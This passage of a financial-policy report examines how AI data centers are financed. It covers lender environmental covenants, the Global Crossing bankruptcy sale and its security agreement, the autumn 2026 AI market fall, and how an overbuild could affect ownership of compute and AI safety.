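5. If the borrower breaks a covenant, the bank works with it on a remedy. If that fails, the bank may call a default.

The last step makes the standard partly enforceable, because it writes an environmental promise into the loan. Banks also share large loans, so one bank that insists on the promise can change the terms for all of them. But the bank chooses whether to enforce that promise, and people harmed by the project have no right to make it.

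The evidence that the Equator Principles change projects is mixed. Bert Scholtens and Lammertjan Dam's *Banking on the Equator* (2007) compared banks that had signed with banks that hadn't. The signatories were larger and had better social and environmental policies, but shareholders barely reacted when a bank signed. Either investors expected the costs to be small or they thought the reputational benefits would cover them. The comparison can't show whether signing improved a bank's conduct, because more responsible banks may have been more likely to sign.

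The Dakota Access oil pipeline in the United States was a harder test of the Equator Principles. Most of its lenders were signatories, yet the Standing Rock Sioux and other opponents argued that the developers hadn't properly consulted them. ING, DNB and BNP Paribas sold their shares of the loan in 2017. As with Blue Owl's refusal in Michigan, this didn't stop construction, and the pipeline opened that year. The dispute did lead to tighter rules for projects in rich countries, where the banks had previously relied mostly on national law.

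Banks can also leave the standard, as Bank of America, Citi, JPMorgan and Wells Fargo did in 2024. Two years later, Bank of America and Citi arranged Anthropic's $63 billion chip financing.

### What an AI version might require

The Equator Principles can already apply to a data center. A signatory that lends to a campus with its own gas plant should consider the plant's pollution. The principles don't require the lender to ask what models the tenant trains in the building or how it tests them.

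No major lender to AI data centers is known to have added such a condition, and the CoreWeave loans and the Michigan bonds show no sign of one. MGX, an equity investor, came slightly closer when it described its investment in Anthropic as supporting "continued investment in safety and interpretability research". That statement describes how Anthropic would use the money, but MGX has not announced any right to withhold it if Anthropic does less of this research.

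Insurers have moved further, but mostly to protect themselves. In 2026, the insurance data company Verisk introduced standard wording that lets American insurers exclude claims involving generative AI from general liability policies. A startup, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, instead offers audits and insurance for companies that meet AIUC-1, its standard for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own). This resembles the Equator Principles because coverage depends partly on conduct, but the standard is aimed at businesses that sell or use agents and does not restrict how a frontier lab trains a new model.

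A lender could borrow from both. It might require the lab to:

- follow a published safety policy
- let outside experts test a model before its release
- report serious incidents and government orders within a few days
- keep enough cash to make its payments during a six-month withdrawal

The last condition would help the lender most directly and would also make a pause easier. On the figures above, six months of payments and other costs would total about $47 billion in the first year. Anthropic already has that much, but a covenant would stop it from spending the reserve on more chips.

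Lenders have a financial reason to care about safety because a serious accident could lead to lawsuits, lost customers or another government order. But Broadcom has promised to protect most of Anthropic's chip lenders, so the senior lenders would expect Broadcom to pay if a dangerous model ruined Anthropic. Blackstone was the first lender to commit to the part of the October financing that Broadcom did not support. It had more reason to ask for conditions, since it had a lot to lose and few other lenders to persuade.

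A small interest-rate discount for good conduct would have little effect. Cutting the rate on the $19.5 billion of unsupported debt by 0.1 percentage points would save about $20 million a year, while Anthropic's revenue was $17.0 billion in a single quarter. Refusing to lend would be a much stronger threat, but it would work only if other lenders didn't provide the money instead.

Giving lenders more say also carries a risk. Lenders want to be repaid, and in an emergency the safest decision for the public may be to withdraw the model that earns most of the money to repay them. A covenant that required outside testing could make a release safer, but one that gave lenders a vote on withdrawals could keep an unsafe model in use. An AI version of the Equator Principles would need to let a lab pause or withdraw a model for safety reasons without defaulting, as long as it kept making its payments.

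## The sale of Global Crossing's network after the telecom overbuild

Lenders have the most say over a project after a default, when they help choose its next owner. This happened repeatedly in telecoms after 2001, because companies had borrowed heavily to lay far more optical fiber than their customers needed. Global Crossing's network reached more than 200 major cities in 27 countries, according to the *Order and Authorization* (2003) in which the FCC, the American telecom regulator, approved its sale. The buyer belonged to Temasek, the Singaporean state fund that now helps finance American data centers.

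### Building ahead of demand

Global Crossing began laying cables in 1997 and planned to sell capacity on them to other carriers. It also bought companies, including the American long-distance carrier Frontier, for over $10 billion in shares, and a British network, for about $1.6 billion in cash, according to its annual report (*Form 10-K*, 2003).

Global Crossing planned to fund further construction by selling assets, including capacity on its finished cables. But rivals were laying cables too, and by 2001 demand was clearly falling behind supply. Light Reading reported that lease prices on long-haul routes fell by an average of 70% in two years. This reduced revenue from the existing network, leaving less money to extend it.

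Some customers were also failing. In January 2001 Global Crossing sold its web-hosting business to Exodus Communications for shares worth $1.9 billion. Exodus also promised to buy at least half of its future network capacity outside Asia from Global Crossing for ten years. Exodus went bankrupt that September, which made the shares worthless and led to the end of the contract. Many of the loans for Anthropic's and OpenAI's data centers also depend on long contracts with a single fast-growing customer, although a guarantor or a large tenant such as Oracle usually stands between the lenders and that customer.

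Global Crossing filed for bankruptcy on January 28, 2002, listing $12.4 billion in debts and $22.4 billion in assets, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Global Crossing Purchase Effort Dies*.

### A controlling stake for $250 million

Hutchison Whampoa, a Hong Kong conglomerate, bid for Global Crossing jointly with Singapore Technologies Telemedia (ST Telemedia), which Temasek owned through another company. Talks with the lenders initially broke down over the price. In August 2002 the two companies agreed to pay $250 million for 61.5% of the reorganized business, a third of what they had proposed in January, according to Channel Futures' *The New Global Crossing*. CBS News reported that Global Crossing's adviser at Blackstone told the court the auction had attracted only three credible bids.

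The sale valued Global Crossing at $607 million, including $200 million of new debt. Light Reading's *Global Crossing Moves Along* puts the cost of building the network at nearly $4 billion, so the deal valued the whole business at about 15% of that.

The table shows how the main groups did by the time the sale closed in December 2003.

| Party | Position before the sale | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
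| Banks | Owed $2.26 billion | Recovered about 25 cents on the dollar |
| Bondholders | Owed $3.8 billion | Received shares, with the bonds trading at about 9 cents on the dollar that autumn |
| Old shareholders | Owned the company | Received nothing |
| ST Telemedia | Paid $250 million | Held 61.5%, worth about $810 million at the first share prices |

The banks' recovery is an estimate based on what the American carrier XO Communications received. XO bought about a third of the bank debt for $158.5 million and received $192 million in cash and shares for it, according to Light Reading's *XO Benefits From GX Revival* (2003). GlobalCapital's *Icahn Makes Play For Global Crossing Bank Debt* reported that XO and its chairman, Carl Icahn, had also been prepared to offer $700 million in cash for all of Global Crossing's assets. The deal with Singapore's ST Telemedia left creditors with 38.5%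 of the shares, whose price soon rose to $33, about three times what ST Telemedia had paid. Counting those shares and future cash payments, the banks and unsecured creditors received around $1.26 billion, or a tenth of the debts listed at the start.

ST Telemedia took a risk for its paper gain. It lent Global Crossing another $200 million so that creditors could have cash instead of notes. The network still needed money for maintenance, and an analyst in CRN's *Global Crossing Emerging From Bankruptcy* expected the company to have "a tough time breaking even" in its first year. Global Crossing was still losing money in 2009.

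### Why Hutchison withdrew

The August 2002 deal also had to pass a CFIUS security review. The law firm Wilmer, Cutler & Pickering (2003) reported that the Defense Department and the FBI raised the strongest objections. The network carried some US government communications, and officials worried about possible ties between Hutchison and the Chinese government. They had no real security concerns about the Singaporean partner.

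Hutchison offered to fill four of the ten board seats with American citizens whom the government would approve. This didn't satisfy CFIUS, which announced a 45-day investigation in a letter dated April 28, 2003. Hutchison withdrew two days later. Hutchison Telecommunications (2003) said it couldn't agree on a structure "within a reasonable investment time frame" and that the stake wasn't central to its strategy. But Global Crossing's *Form 10-K* (2004) states that it had become apparent that CFIUS would not approve the deal if Hutchison took part. So the government kept Hutchison out without formally banning the purchase.

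ST Telemedia took over Hutchison's half. President Bush (2003), in *Presidential Letter*, told Congress in September that he would not block the investment.

American officials had much less influence over who bought the company's Asian cables. Global Crossing's Asian affiliate went through a separate bankruptcy, and in March 2003 it sold nearly all its assets to the Chinese state carrier China Netcom and two investment firms. China Netcom later bought out its partners, which left a Chinese state company owning a network that linked Japan, Taiwan, South Korea and other Asian markets, while Hutchison couldn't buy a minority stake in the rest of the group.

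### What the Singaporean owner agreed to

ST Telemedia gained the right to nominate eight of Global Crossing's ten directors. In return, the two companies signed a network security agreement with the FBI and the departments of Justice, Defense and Homeland Security. The text, published with the FCC's *Organizational Charts* for the deal, contains these main terms:

- Global Crossing had to keep the equipment for its American network in the United States and control it from there.
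- It had to store American customers' communications and records in the United States, and couldn't give them to a foreign government without the consent of the Justice Department or an American court.
- Half of ST Telemedia's nominees to the board had to be independent American citizens eligible for security clearances. One of these security directors had to attend any board meeting that affected the agreement.
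- A security director had to approve new network hardware, with simpler rules for less sensitive purchases.
- An outside firm had to screen employees with sensitive access, and the government could reject any of them.
- Global Crossing had to keep records of its discussions with ST Telemedia about security and major equipment, and pay for an annual audit.
- Officials could inspect the network's American facilities on 30 minutes' notice.

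The final agreement required four of the eight nominees to be American citizens, the same number Hutchison had offered. It also had many operating rules, so the two offers weren't identical, but the buyer's identity clearly mattered a great deal.

Global Crossing expected the agreement to cost it about $5 million in 2004 and $2.5 million a year after that. Even if ST Telemedia had paid all of this itself, the cost would have been small compared with the value of controlling the network. A buyer getting such a large discount can afford to meet strict conditions, and creditors who have waited more than a year for their money have little reason to object.

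The FCC made the agreement a condition of its approval, so Global Crossing could lose the licenses it needed to operate if it seriously breached the agreement. Federal agencies asked for the same commitments, with one amendment, in a later licensing case before the FCC (2006).

An agreement like Global Crossing's could address many of the worries about MGX's stake in Aligned, such as who hires the guards and who can see how much power a tenant uses. But Global Crossing's agreement put almost no limits on what customers did with the network. An AI version would protect a lab's secrets but would not limit how the lab trained or tested its models.

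### Idle fiber and busy chips

The sale suggests how an overbuild could change who owns AI compute:

1. Excess supply pushes prices down until an owner can't pay its debts.
2. Its lenders don't want to run the assets themselves, so they look for a buyer.
3. Many companies that could run the assets are short of money for the same reason, which keeps bids low.
4. An investor with cash and patience buys control.
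5. If the sale needs official approval, the government can reject the buyer or set conditions.

The first step hasn't happened to AI compute in the United States. In April 2001, carriers were using less than 3% of the capacity of the American long-distance network, according to the Dallas Fed. The share of fibers in use was higher. Lightwave's *Is too much fiber not enough?* cites a Merrill Lynch estimate that carriers had "lit" 35% of their fiber, meaning they had installed the equipment to send data through it, but most lit fibers used only a few of the many channels of light they could carry. Laser Focus World's *An unsolved mystery* gives a lower estimate from TeleGeography, a research firm, that a tenth of fibers carried traffic and used a tenth of their channels, which comes to 1% of the possible channels.

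Much of this idle capacity was fiber that had been laid but not lit. The carrier Qwest said that lighting fiber cost one to two times as much as laying it (Shread, 2001, *Telecom Shakeout, Part II*), so dark fiber accounted for only a third to a half of the cost of a working line. An AI company pays for its chips before they do any work, so leaving 20% of them idle would be far more expensive than leaving 20% of fiber dark.

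AI companies rarely publish how busy their chips are. Alderson's *Are we really repeating the telecoms crash with AI datacenters?* argues that providers have very high utilization and still run short at peak times, but it relies partly on one unnamed hyperscaler. CoreWeave's prices are better evidence. In November 2026 the company was charging at least 60% more per megawatt on short contracts than on long ones, which suggests a shortage. China may be an exception. Fierce Network's *Will data centers follow fiber as the new tech ‘glut’?* cited reports that utilization there was only 20% to 30% in 2025.

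High utilization doesn't rule out an overbuild. Global Crossing carried more than five billion minutes of calls a month while bankrupt, but at prices too low to support its debts. An AI lab can also keep its chips busy with research funded by investors rather than customers. If investors stopped funding that research, the chips could quickly become idle.

AI chips differ from fiber most in how long they stay useful. Global Crossing spent more than 22 months in bankruptcy, a short time for cables that can last for decades. For AI chips, 22 months is 31% of a six-year useful life and 46% of a four-year one. Lenders would therefore lose a lot by waiting for a long security review or a better market.

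Data center buildings and grid connections are more like fiber than the chips are, because they last a long time and can't be moved. A patient foreign investor might well buy an empty campus cheaply after a crash. The chips would need a buyer much sooner, and unlike the cables, they could be moved abroad.

### Who could buy seized AI chips

Suppose lenders seize a large cluster of Nvidia chips in Texas. The table shows four possible buyers.

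| Buyer | Why it might buy | Export license | CFIUS approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| American hyperscaler | It has customers and can run the chips | Not if they stay in the United States | No |
| American supplier, such as Nvidia | It wants to keep cheap used chips from competing with new ones | Not if they stay in the United States | No |
| Neocloud | It could undercut rivals that paid full price | Not if they stay in the United States | Possibly, if it is foreign-owned |
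| Foreign state fund | It wants a cheap investment or chips for its own country | Usually, if it ships them home | Possibly, depending on what it buys |

CFIUS reviews purchases of American businesses, but its rules exclude assets that don't amount to a business. A foreign fund could probably buy racks from a warehouse without a review. If it bought the company that owned the racks, along with its customer contracts and staff, CFIUS could treat the deal much as it treated the sale of Global Crossing.

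The fund would then need an export license to ship the chips to most of the likely destinations. Temasek would need one to send them to Singapore, for example, and MGX would need one for the UAE, although G42 currently wouldn't need one. A fund that left the chips in Texas would avoid the license but would need a company to operate them.

If one borrower fails while compute is scarce, a hyperscaler or supplier seems the most likely buyer. Either could act quickly, and a supplier that guaranteed the loan might already have the right to take over the lease, as Broadcom does with Anthropic's racks. Those racks would also have fewer potential buyers than Nvidia's, because they contain Google's TPUs, which fewer companies use.

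In an industry-wide crash, hyperscalers might have too many chips of their own, suppliers could be paying on several guarantees at once, and most neoclouds would struggle to borrow. The lenders might then have as few serious bidders as Global Crossing had, and state funds could be among them. American officials would have strong bargaining power over a foreign buyer, but the chips would lose value with each month of negotiation.

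Federal officials would have much less power over an American buyer. The FCC's *Level 3 and Global Crossing* (2011) records that the agency had to approve Global Crossing's later sale to Level 3, an American carrier, because the network's licenses changed hands. AI data centers have no equivalent federal operating license. Antitrust officials might review a very large purchase, but a hyperscaler could otherwise buy a failed lab's chips and keep them in Texas without federal officials having an obvious chance to set security conditions.

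## The market fall of autumn 2026 and who would bear an overbuild's losses

By early December 2026, no large AI data center was known to have changed owners through a default, the way Global Crossing's network did, but investors had become much more worried that some would. AI shares fell sharply several times that autumn, and the weakest borrowers had to pay far more to borrow than they had in the summer.

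### How AI shares fell

The Nasdaq Composite, an American share index with many technology companies, reached a record on October 6. The table shows the main falls after that.

| Date | What fell | Reasons given |
|---|---|---|
| October 14 | CoreWeave's shares by about 15.5%, and chip shares for a sixth day running | Selling of CoreWeave's bonds, and unexpectedly high inflation |
| November 5 | The Nasdaq by 5.5% and the broader S&P 500 by 4.4% | Votes against data centers, and worries about financing |
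| November 16 to 20 | The value of Nasdaq companies by more than $4 trillion, some of which soon returned | Changing expectations of AI earnings |
| December 4 | The Nasdaq by 2.4% and Nvidia by 7.8% | A late Nvidia filing, and flat revenue at OpenAI |

*AI tremors felt in corporate bond market* (Phillips and Peck, 2026) found no single cause for the October fall. Inflation data that morning had briefly pushed the yield on ten-year US government bonds above 5.30%, and higher rates hurt companies that have to keep borrowing. Michael Intrator, CoreWeave's chief executive, told staff that the market sometimes "misunderstands and acts irrationally".

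The November fall had a political cause. Two days earlier, voters had overwhelmingly rejected data centers in local ballots (Oreskovic, 2026, *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid*). Democrats had also won the midterm elections, and investors feared that they would slow construction. The Nasdaq ended the day about 12% below its record (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*).

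Among the owners of compute, neoclouds' shares fell much more that day than those of the large cloud companies. Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026) reports falls of 12% for CoreWeave and 15% for Nebius, compared with 2% to 2.5% for Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft. Both neoclouds had lost at least half their value in a month.

The December news was more worrying for lenders because it concerned demand. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, about the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below its target for the quarter, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026). Shares in Oracle, which owes rent on OpenAI's sites whatever OpenAI earns, fell to their lowest price in more than three years.

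### What lenders charged

CoreWeave sold bonds in June that pay 9.625% and mature in 2032. Their yield passed 16% in early November, according to Owen's *What CoreWeave's 16% bond yield says about AI debt* (2026). At that yield, a buyer pays about 77 cents for each dollar of face value. Borrowers below investment grade were paying 8.41% on average in mid-October, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave’s High-Yield Bond Yield Reaches 15% as Borrowing Costs Rise* (2026), so most of the rise in CoreWeave's yield was specific to the company.

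CoreWeave's accounts help explain why. Interest was taking up about a quarter of its revenue, and it planned to spend $35 billion to $39 billion on equipment and sites in 2026, nearly three times the top of its revenue forecast, according to Huxiu's *CoreWeave债券收益率逼近15%引发AI算力股大跌，融资扩张模式承压* (2026).

The cost of insuring CoreWeave's debt gives a rough idea of how likely investors think a default is. On November 25 it reached a record 13.14% of the debt per year, as Prior (2026) reports in *CoreWeave (NASDAQ: CRWV) Credit Default Swaps Signal 68% Default Risk*. If lenders recover 40% after a default, which is the usual assumption, the implied chance of a default within five years is:

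1 − e^(−0.1314 × 5 / 0.6) ≈ 67%

The true chance is probably lower, because sellers of this insurance also want a reward for taking the risk. The figure is still striking for a company that reported $104 billion of orders in the second quarter.

Lenders had changed their minds about CoreWeave before. A developer building a data center for it paid 10% on its bonds in November 2025 and 7% in June 2026, according to *CoreWeave borrowing costs drop from 10% to 7% in six months* (Stan, 2026). Around September, affiliates of Blue Owl paid 9.25% on $1.1 billion of bonds for a CoreWeave site in Virginia. That was about 2.7 percentage points above the average for similarly rated debt, according to *AI算力融资正被重新定价* (华尔街见闻).

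Hyperion's bonds fell before the autumn, from a peak of about 110 cents on the dollar after their sale in October 2025 to 96 cents by July, according to 赵 in *AI烧钱开始涨价！Meta再融资120亿美元，借钱成本明显上升*. On $27.3 billion of bonds, that is a paper loss of $3.8 billion. Companies had meanwhile sold $270 billion of new AI-related debt by early July, nearly twice the total for all of 2025, according to a Bank of America count that 李 reports in *Meta为AI"烧钱"付出代价*.

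Some companies had trouble borrowing even with a strong tenant. CleanSpark, which is developing a data center for Meta, had to offer investors big concessions, according to The Information's *Meta Data Center Deal Tests Limits of AI Debt Markets*. The Information's *Jane Street-Linked Data Center Debt Sours* reports that debt linked to the trading firm Jane Street also lost value. Several companies postponed share offerings, including Firmus, an Australian data center operator that Nvidia had invested in.

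Withdrawals from private credit funds are a less useful signal. Many funds for individual investors cap withdrawals at about 5% of the fund's value each quarter, and the funds also lend to companies that have nothing to do with AI. Withdrawals could still affect construction. *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks*, an International Monetary Fund (IMF) article (Vamvakidis and Wu, 2026), points out that lending funds have promised to supply money on demand. Borrowers may ask for it just when the funds are short of cash.

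Lenders had become choosier, but strong borrowers could still raise plenty of money. In November, investors placed €53 billion of orders for a €9 billion Meta bond. Anthropic's $63 billion chip financing came after CoreWeave's October slump, and Oracle raised $20 billion in November. James Martin, a credit strategist at the bank SMBC, said investors were "still comfortable" financing projects further from completion but wanted more compensation, according to a Reuters report in Slashdot's *CoreWeave's Debt Stress Tests Private Credit's AI Financing Boom* (2026).

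### From a failed lab to a life insurer

In an invented example of how one loss moves through the system, a neocloud rents a 100-megawatt building and fills it with chips for a single AI lab.

- The building costs $1.5 billion. Its owner borrows $1.2 billion at 7% over 15 years, and investors put in the other $0.3 billion. A sovereign fund supplies a third of their money.
- The chips cost $4 billion. The neocloud's subsidiary borrows $3 billion from senior lenders at 6% and $0.5 billion from junior lenders at 9%, both over five years. The neocloud pays the rest.
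- The chip supplier promises to cover up to $1 billion of the senior chip lenders' losses.

After two years, demand for AI turns out to be much weaker than expected. At first only the lab's shareholders lose money, because the lab's take-or-pay contract makes it pay for chips it doesn't need. Then the lab runs out of cash. The neocloud can't find another customer, so it stops repaying the chip loans and paying rent on the building. The chips sell for only $0.7 billion because other companies are selling theirs too. The empty building sells for $0.8 billion.

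| Party | Position after two years | Receives | Loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neocloud | Put in $0.5 billion | Nothing | $0.5 billion |
| Junior chip lenders | Owed $0.3 billion | Nothing | $0.3 billion |
| Chip supplier | Promised up to $1 billion | Nothing | $1 billion |
| Senior chip lenders | Owed $1.9 billion | $0.7 billion from the sale, $1 billion from the supplier | $0.2 billion |
| Building's investors | Put in $0.3 billion | Nothing | $0.3 billion, a third of it the sovereign fund's |
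| Building's lenders | Owed $1.1 billion | $0.8 billion | $0.3 billion |

The table excludes any profits the owners took out in the first two years. The senior chip lenders lose about a tenth of what they are owed if the supplier pays, but would lose almost two-thirds if it couldn't.

Suppose a life insurer has $50 billion of assets and owes its policyholders $46 billion, leaving $4 billion of capital to absorb losses. It has put $5 billion into the senior debt of projects like this one. The senior chip lenders and the building's lenders together lose $0.5 billion of the $3 billion they are owed, or 17%. If every project failed in the same way, the insurer would lose about $0.8 billion. Its owners would bear that loss, and the policyholders would still get their pensions.

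If the suppliers couldn't pay either, the lenders would lose half their money and the insurer would lose $2.5 billion. The insurer could still pay its policyholders but would have only $1.5 billion of capital left. Regulators would probably intervene, and worried customers might cash in their policies, forcing the insurer to sell other assets at bad prices. Policyholders are therefore well protected if one data center fails, but much less so if the guarantors fail with it.

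Losses could realistically spread this way. Apollo's insurer, Athene, bought some of the senior debt on Anthropic's chips. Vamvakidis and Wu report that insurers and pension funds have put more money into assets that are hard to sell and increasingly rely on the same asset managers. Several of these investors might therefore try to sell the same kind of loan at once.

If a sovereign fund also owns shares in the lab, it has more to lose on those shares than on its part of the building. A collapse in Anthropic's value, for example, could cost MGX far more than a few empty data centers. But a state fund owes nothing to policyholders and can wait. It might buy the chips or the building from the lenders, as Temasek's company did with Global Crossing.

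A guarantee could also leave some losses uncovered. Meta could end its lease at the El Paso campus without penalty if a serious accident delayed the project by more than 18 months, according to an S&P report that 赵 describes.

### The same companies behind many loans

The example has one lab and one supplier. The real loans also depend on a small number of companies, and some have a guarantor whose own business depends on the tenant.

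| Company | Role | Financing that depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Pays for the chips and buildings | $97.5 billion for chips, about $31 billion for buildings |
| Broadcom | Guarantor | Up to $72.5 billion of Anthropic's chip debt |
| Google | Guarantor | Part of the debt on five Fluidstack sites, and the senior debt at Hubbard |
| Meta | Tenant, customer and guarantor | $39.9 billion of bonds for Hyperion and El Paso, $12.8 billion of CoreWeave loans |
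| OpenAI, through Oracle | Oracle pays the rent and OpenAI uses the compute | About $70 billion for sites in four states |

Around $250 billion of financing therefore depends on just three AI developers: Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI. A fund that owns some of Anthropic's chip debt and some of Lake Mariner's debt has two guarantors, Broadcom and Google, but both loans would be in trouble if Anthropic failed. Broadcom would also lose one of its biggest customers just as it had to pay on its guarantee.

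Some of the same lenders also have money in more than one of these projects. PIMCO reportedly bought $18 billion of Hyperion's bonds and about $10 billion of the bonds for Oracle's Michigan site. Blackstone has lent against Anthropic's and CoreWeave's chips, and it owns part of the Michigan site. The investment firm Carlyle, which expects private credit to supply roughly $1 trillion for AI infrastructure, advises investors to limit their exposure now, before the buildout speeds up further.

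Suppliers' investments in their customers create another link. Vamvakidis and Wu counted 14 deals since 2023 in which companies supplied $300 billion of equity and $650 billion of debt in exchange for $1.4 trillion of future revenue. If a customer got into trouble, its investor could lose sales at the same time as its stake lost value.

### The official warnings

Regulators and rating agencies have measured the risk in different ways.

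| Source | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Moody's | $2.8 trillion | Obligations that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle keep off their balance sheets |
| Bank of England | Over $4 trillion | The hyperscalers' debts, leases, purchase commitments, guarantees and backup facilities |
| IMF | $950 billion | The equity and debt in the 14 deals |

These figures overlap, so adding them up would double-count. EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026) describes the $4 trillion as potential exposure, and none of the figures is a forecast of losses.

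The Bank of England is mainly concerned about how closely the borrowers and lenders are now connected. In its *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published in November, it calls AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warns that trouble in one place is more likely to spread. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports that the Bank expects hyperscalers to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, about 8% of all investment-grade corporate bonds.

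Economists at the Bank for International Settlements had warned in March that such trouble could reach banks. The IMF tested banks against a severe economic shock and found that banks holding 22% of global banking assets would fall below their capital requirements, up from 18% a year earlier. An AI crash could be part of such a shock, though the test wasn't specific to AI. The IMF wants limits on how much banks can lend to AI companies and private credit funds.

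The autumn fall in shares was a mild test of these fears. Some hedge funds made it worse by cutting their borrowing, but the Bank of England found little effect on other markets and judged that the British financial system had held up well. The warnings about hidden connections seem the most convincing. The figures in the trillions are harder to judge, since nobody knows how much of the capacity will have customers.

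### Whether demand still exceeds supply

The prices customers pay are the best evidence of a shortage. CoreWeave charges a premium for short contracts, and Anthropic accepted a high price from SpaceX to get compute quickly. Anthropic's revenue also grew by 47% between the second quarter and the third. Neither CoreWeave nor Anthropic could charge or earn so much if large numbers of chips were idle.

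The backlash against data centers could prolong the shortage. Reuters reports that UBS analysts estimated pauses in construction might put around 30% of the American capacity expected in 2028 at risk. That would badly hurt owners of half-built sites but help owners of finished ones, who would have fewer competitors.

Despite today's shortage, there could be an overbuild in 2028, because the contracts are based on revenue continuing to grow quickly. OpenAI's contract with Oracle averages $60 billion a year, more than OpenAI's annualized revenue in November. Anthropic's commitments average $9.8 billion a month from October 2027. To keep its third-quarter ratio of revenue to compute spending, Anthropic would need about $17 billion of revenue a month, three times what it was earning.

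If Anthropic had to reach that level by the end of 2027, its revenue would need to grow by about 24% a quarter, half its latest pace. That seems achievable, though few companies grow so fast for so long. OpenAI's lack of growth in the autumn is a bigger concern, especially if some of its customers have moved to Anthropic. On current evidence, there is no general overbuild yet. The first sign of one would probably be a large lab missing its revenue targets for several quarters, because take-or-pay contracts would keep the rent coming in for a while after demand weakened.

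### What an overbuild could do to AI safety

No AI overbuild has happened, so any prediction about its effects on safety rests partly on the telecom crash and partly on reasoning.

The best-supported prediction is that fewer, larger companies would own the compute. Global Crossing's network went to a state-owned investor and later to a bigger American carrier. In November's fall, neoclouds lost a far larger share of their value than hyperscalers did, which made it harder for neoclouds to raise money and easier for hyperscalers to buy them. A government could inspect five owners more easily than fifty. But more labs would have to rent from their rivals, and a few very rich companies might be better able to resist rules they disliked.

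Compute would also become cheaper. The 70% fall in fiber lease prices over two years is good evidence for this. At CoreWeave's recent short-contract price of $40 million per megawatt a year, renting 100 megawatts for three months costs $1 billion. After a 70% fall it would cost $300 million, which many more developers could afford. Simple reasoning, rather than direct evidence, suggests that some of them would be less careful than today's leading labs. University researchers and safety organizations could also afford more compute, but would probably still have much less money to spend on it than developers.

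Cheap chips could also weaken export controls. In December, when legal buyers were still paying high prices, senators questioned Nvidia's chief executive over the suspected diversion of chips. An owner close to bankruptcy would have more reason to sell to whoever offered cash without asking where the chips were going.

A lab that is short of money might release a model before it finishes testing. Anthropic is under financial pressure from its spending commitments and Google's revenue targets for it, but there is no public evidence that such pressure has caused a lab to cut testing short. In an overbuild, however, a lab would have less cash to cover a delay, and a rival with plenty of cheap compute could take its customers more quickly.

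Frontier training might slow down even though compute would be cheap. The largest training runs need new clusters with the latest chips, and lenders who had just lost money would be reluctant to pay for them. Higher borrowing costs have already hurt weaker developers, which is some evidence for this. It is much less certain that a slowdown would improve safety. Researchers would have more time to study existing models, but a lab cutting costs might lay off some of those researchers.

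The government might also rescue a lab or a large owner of compute and demand something in return, though this is the most speculative effect. In 2009, the US government rescued General Motors and Chrysler on the condition that they restructure. A rescued lab would have little power to refuse outside testing or limits on what it released, and the government could set those conditions much faster than Congress could pass a law. But officials who had put public money into a lab would also want it to succeed, which could make them slower to take its most profitable model off the market.
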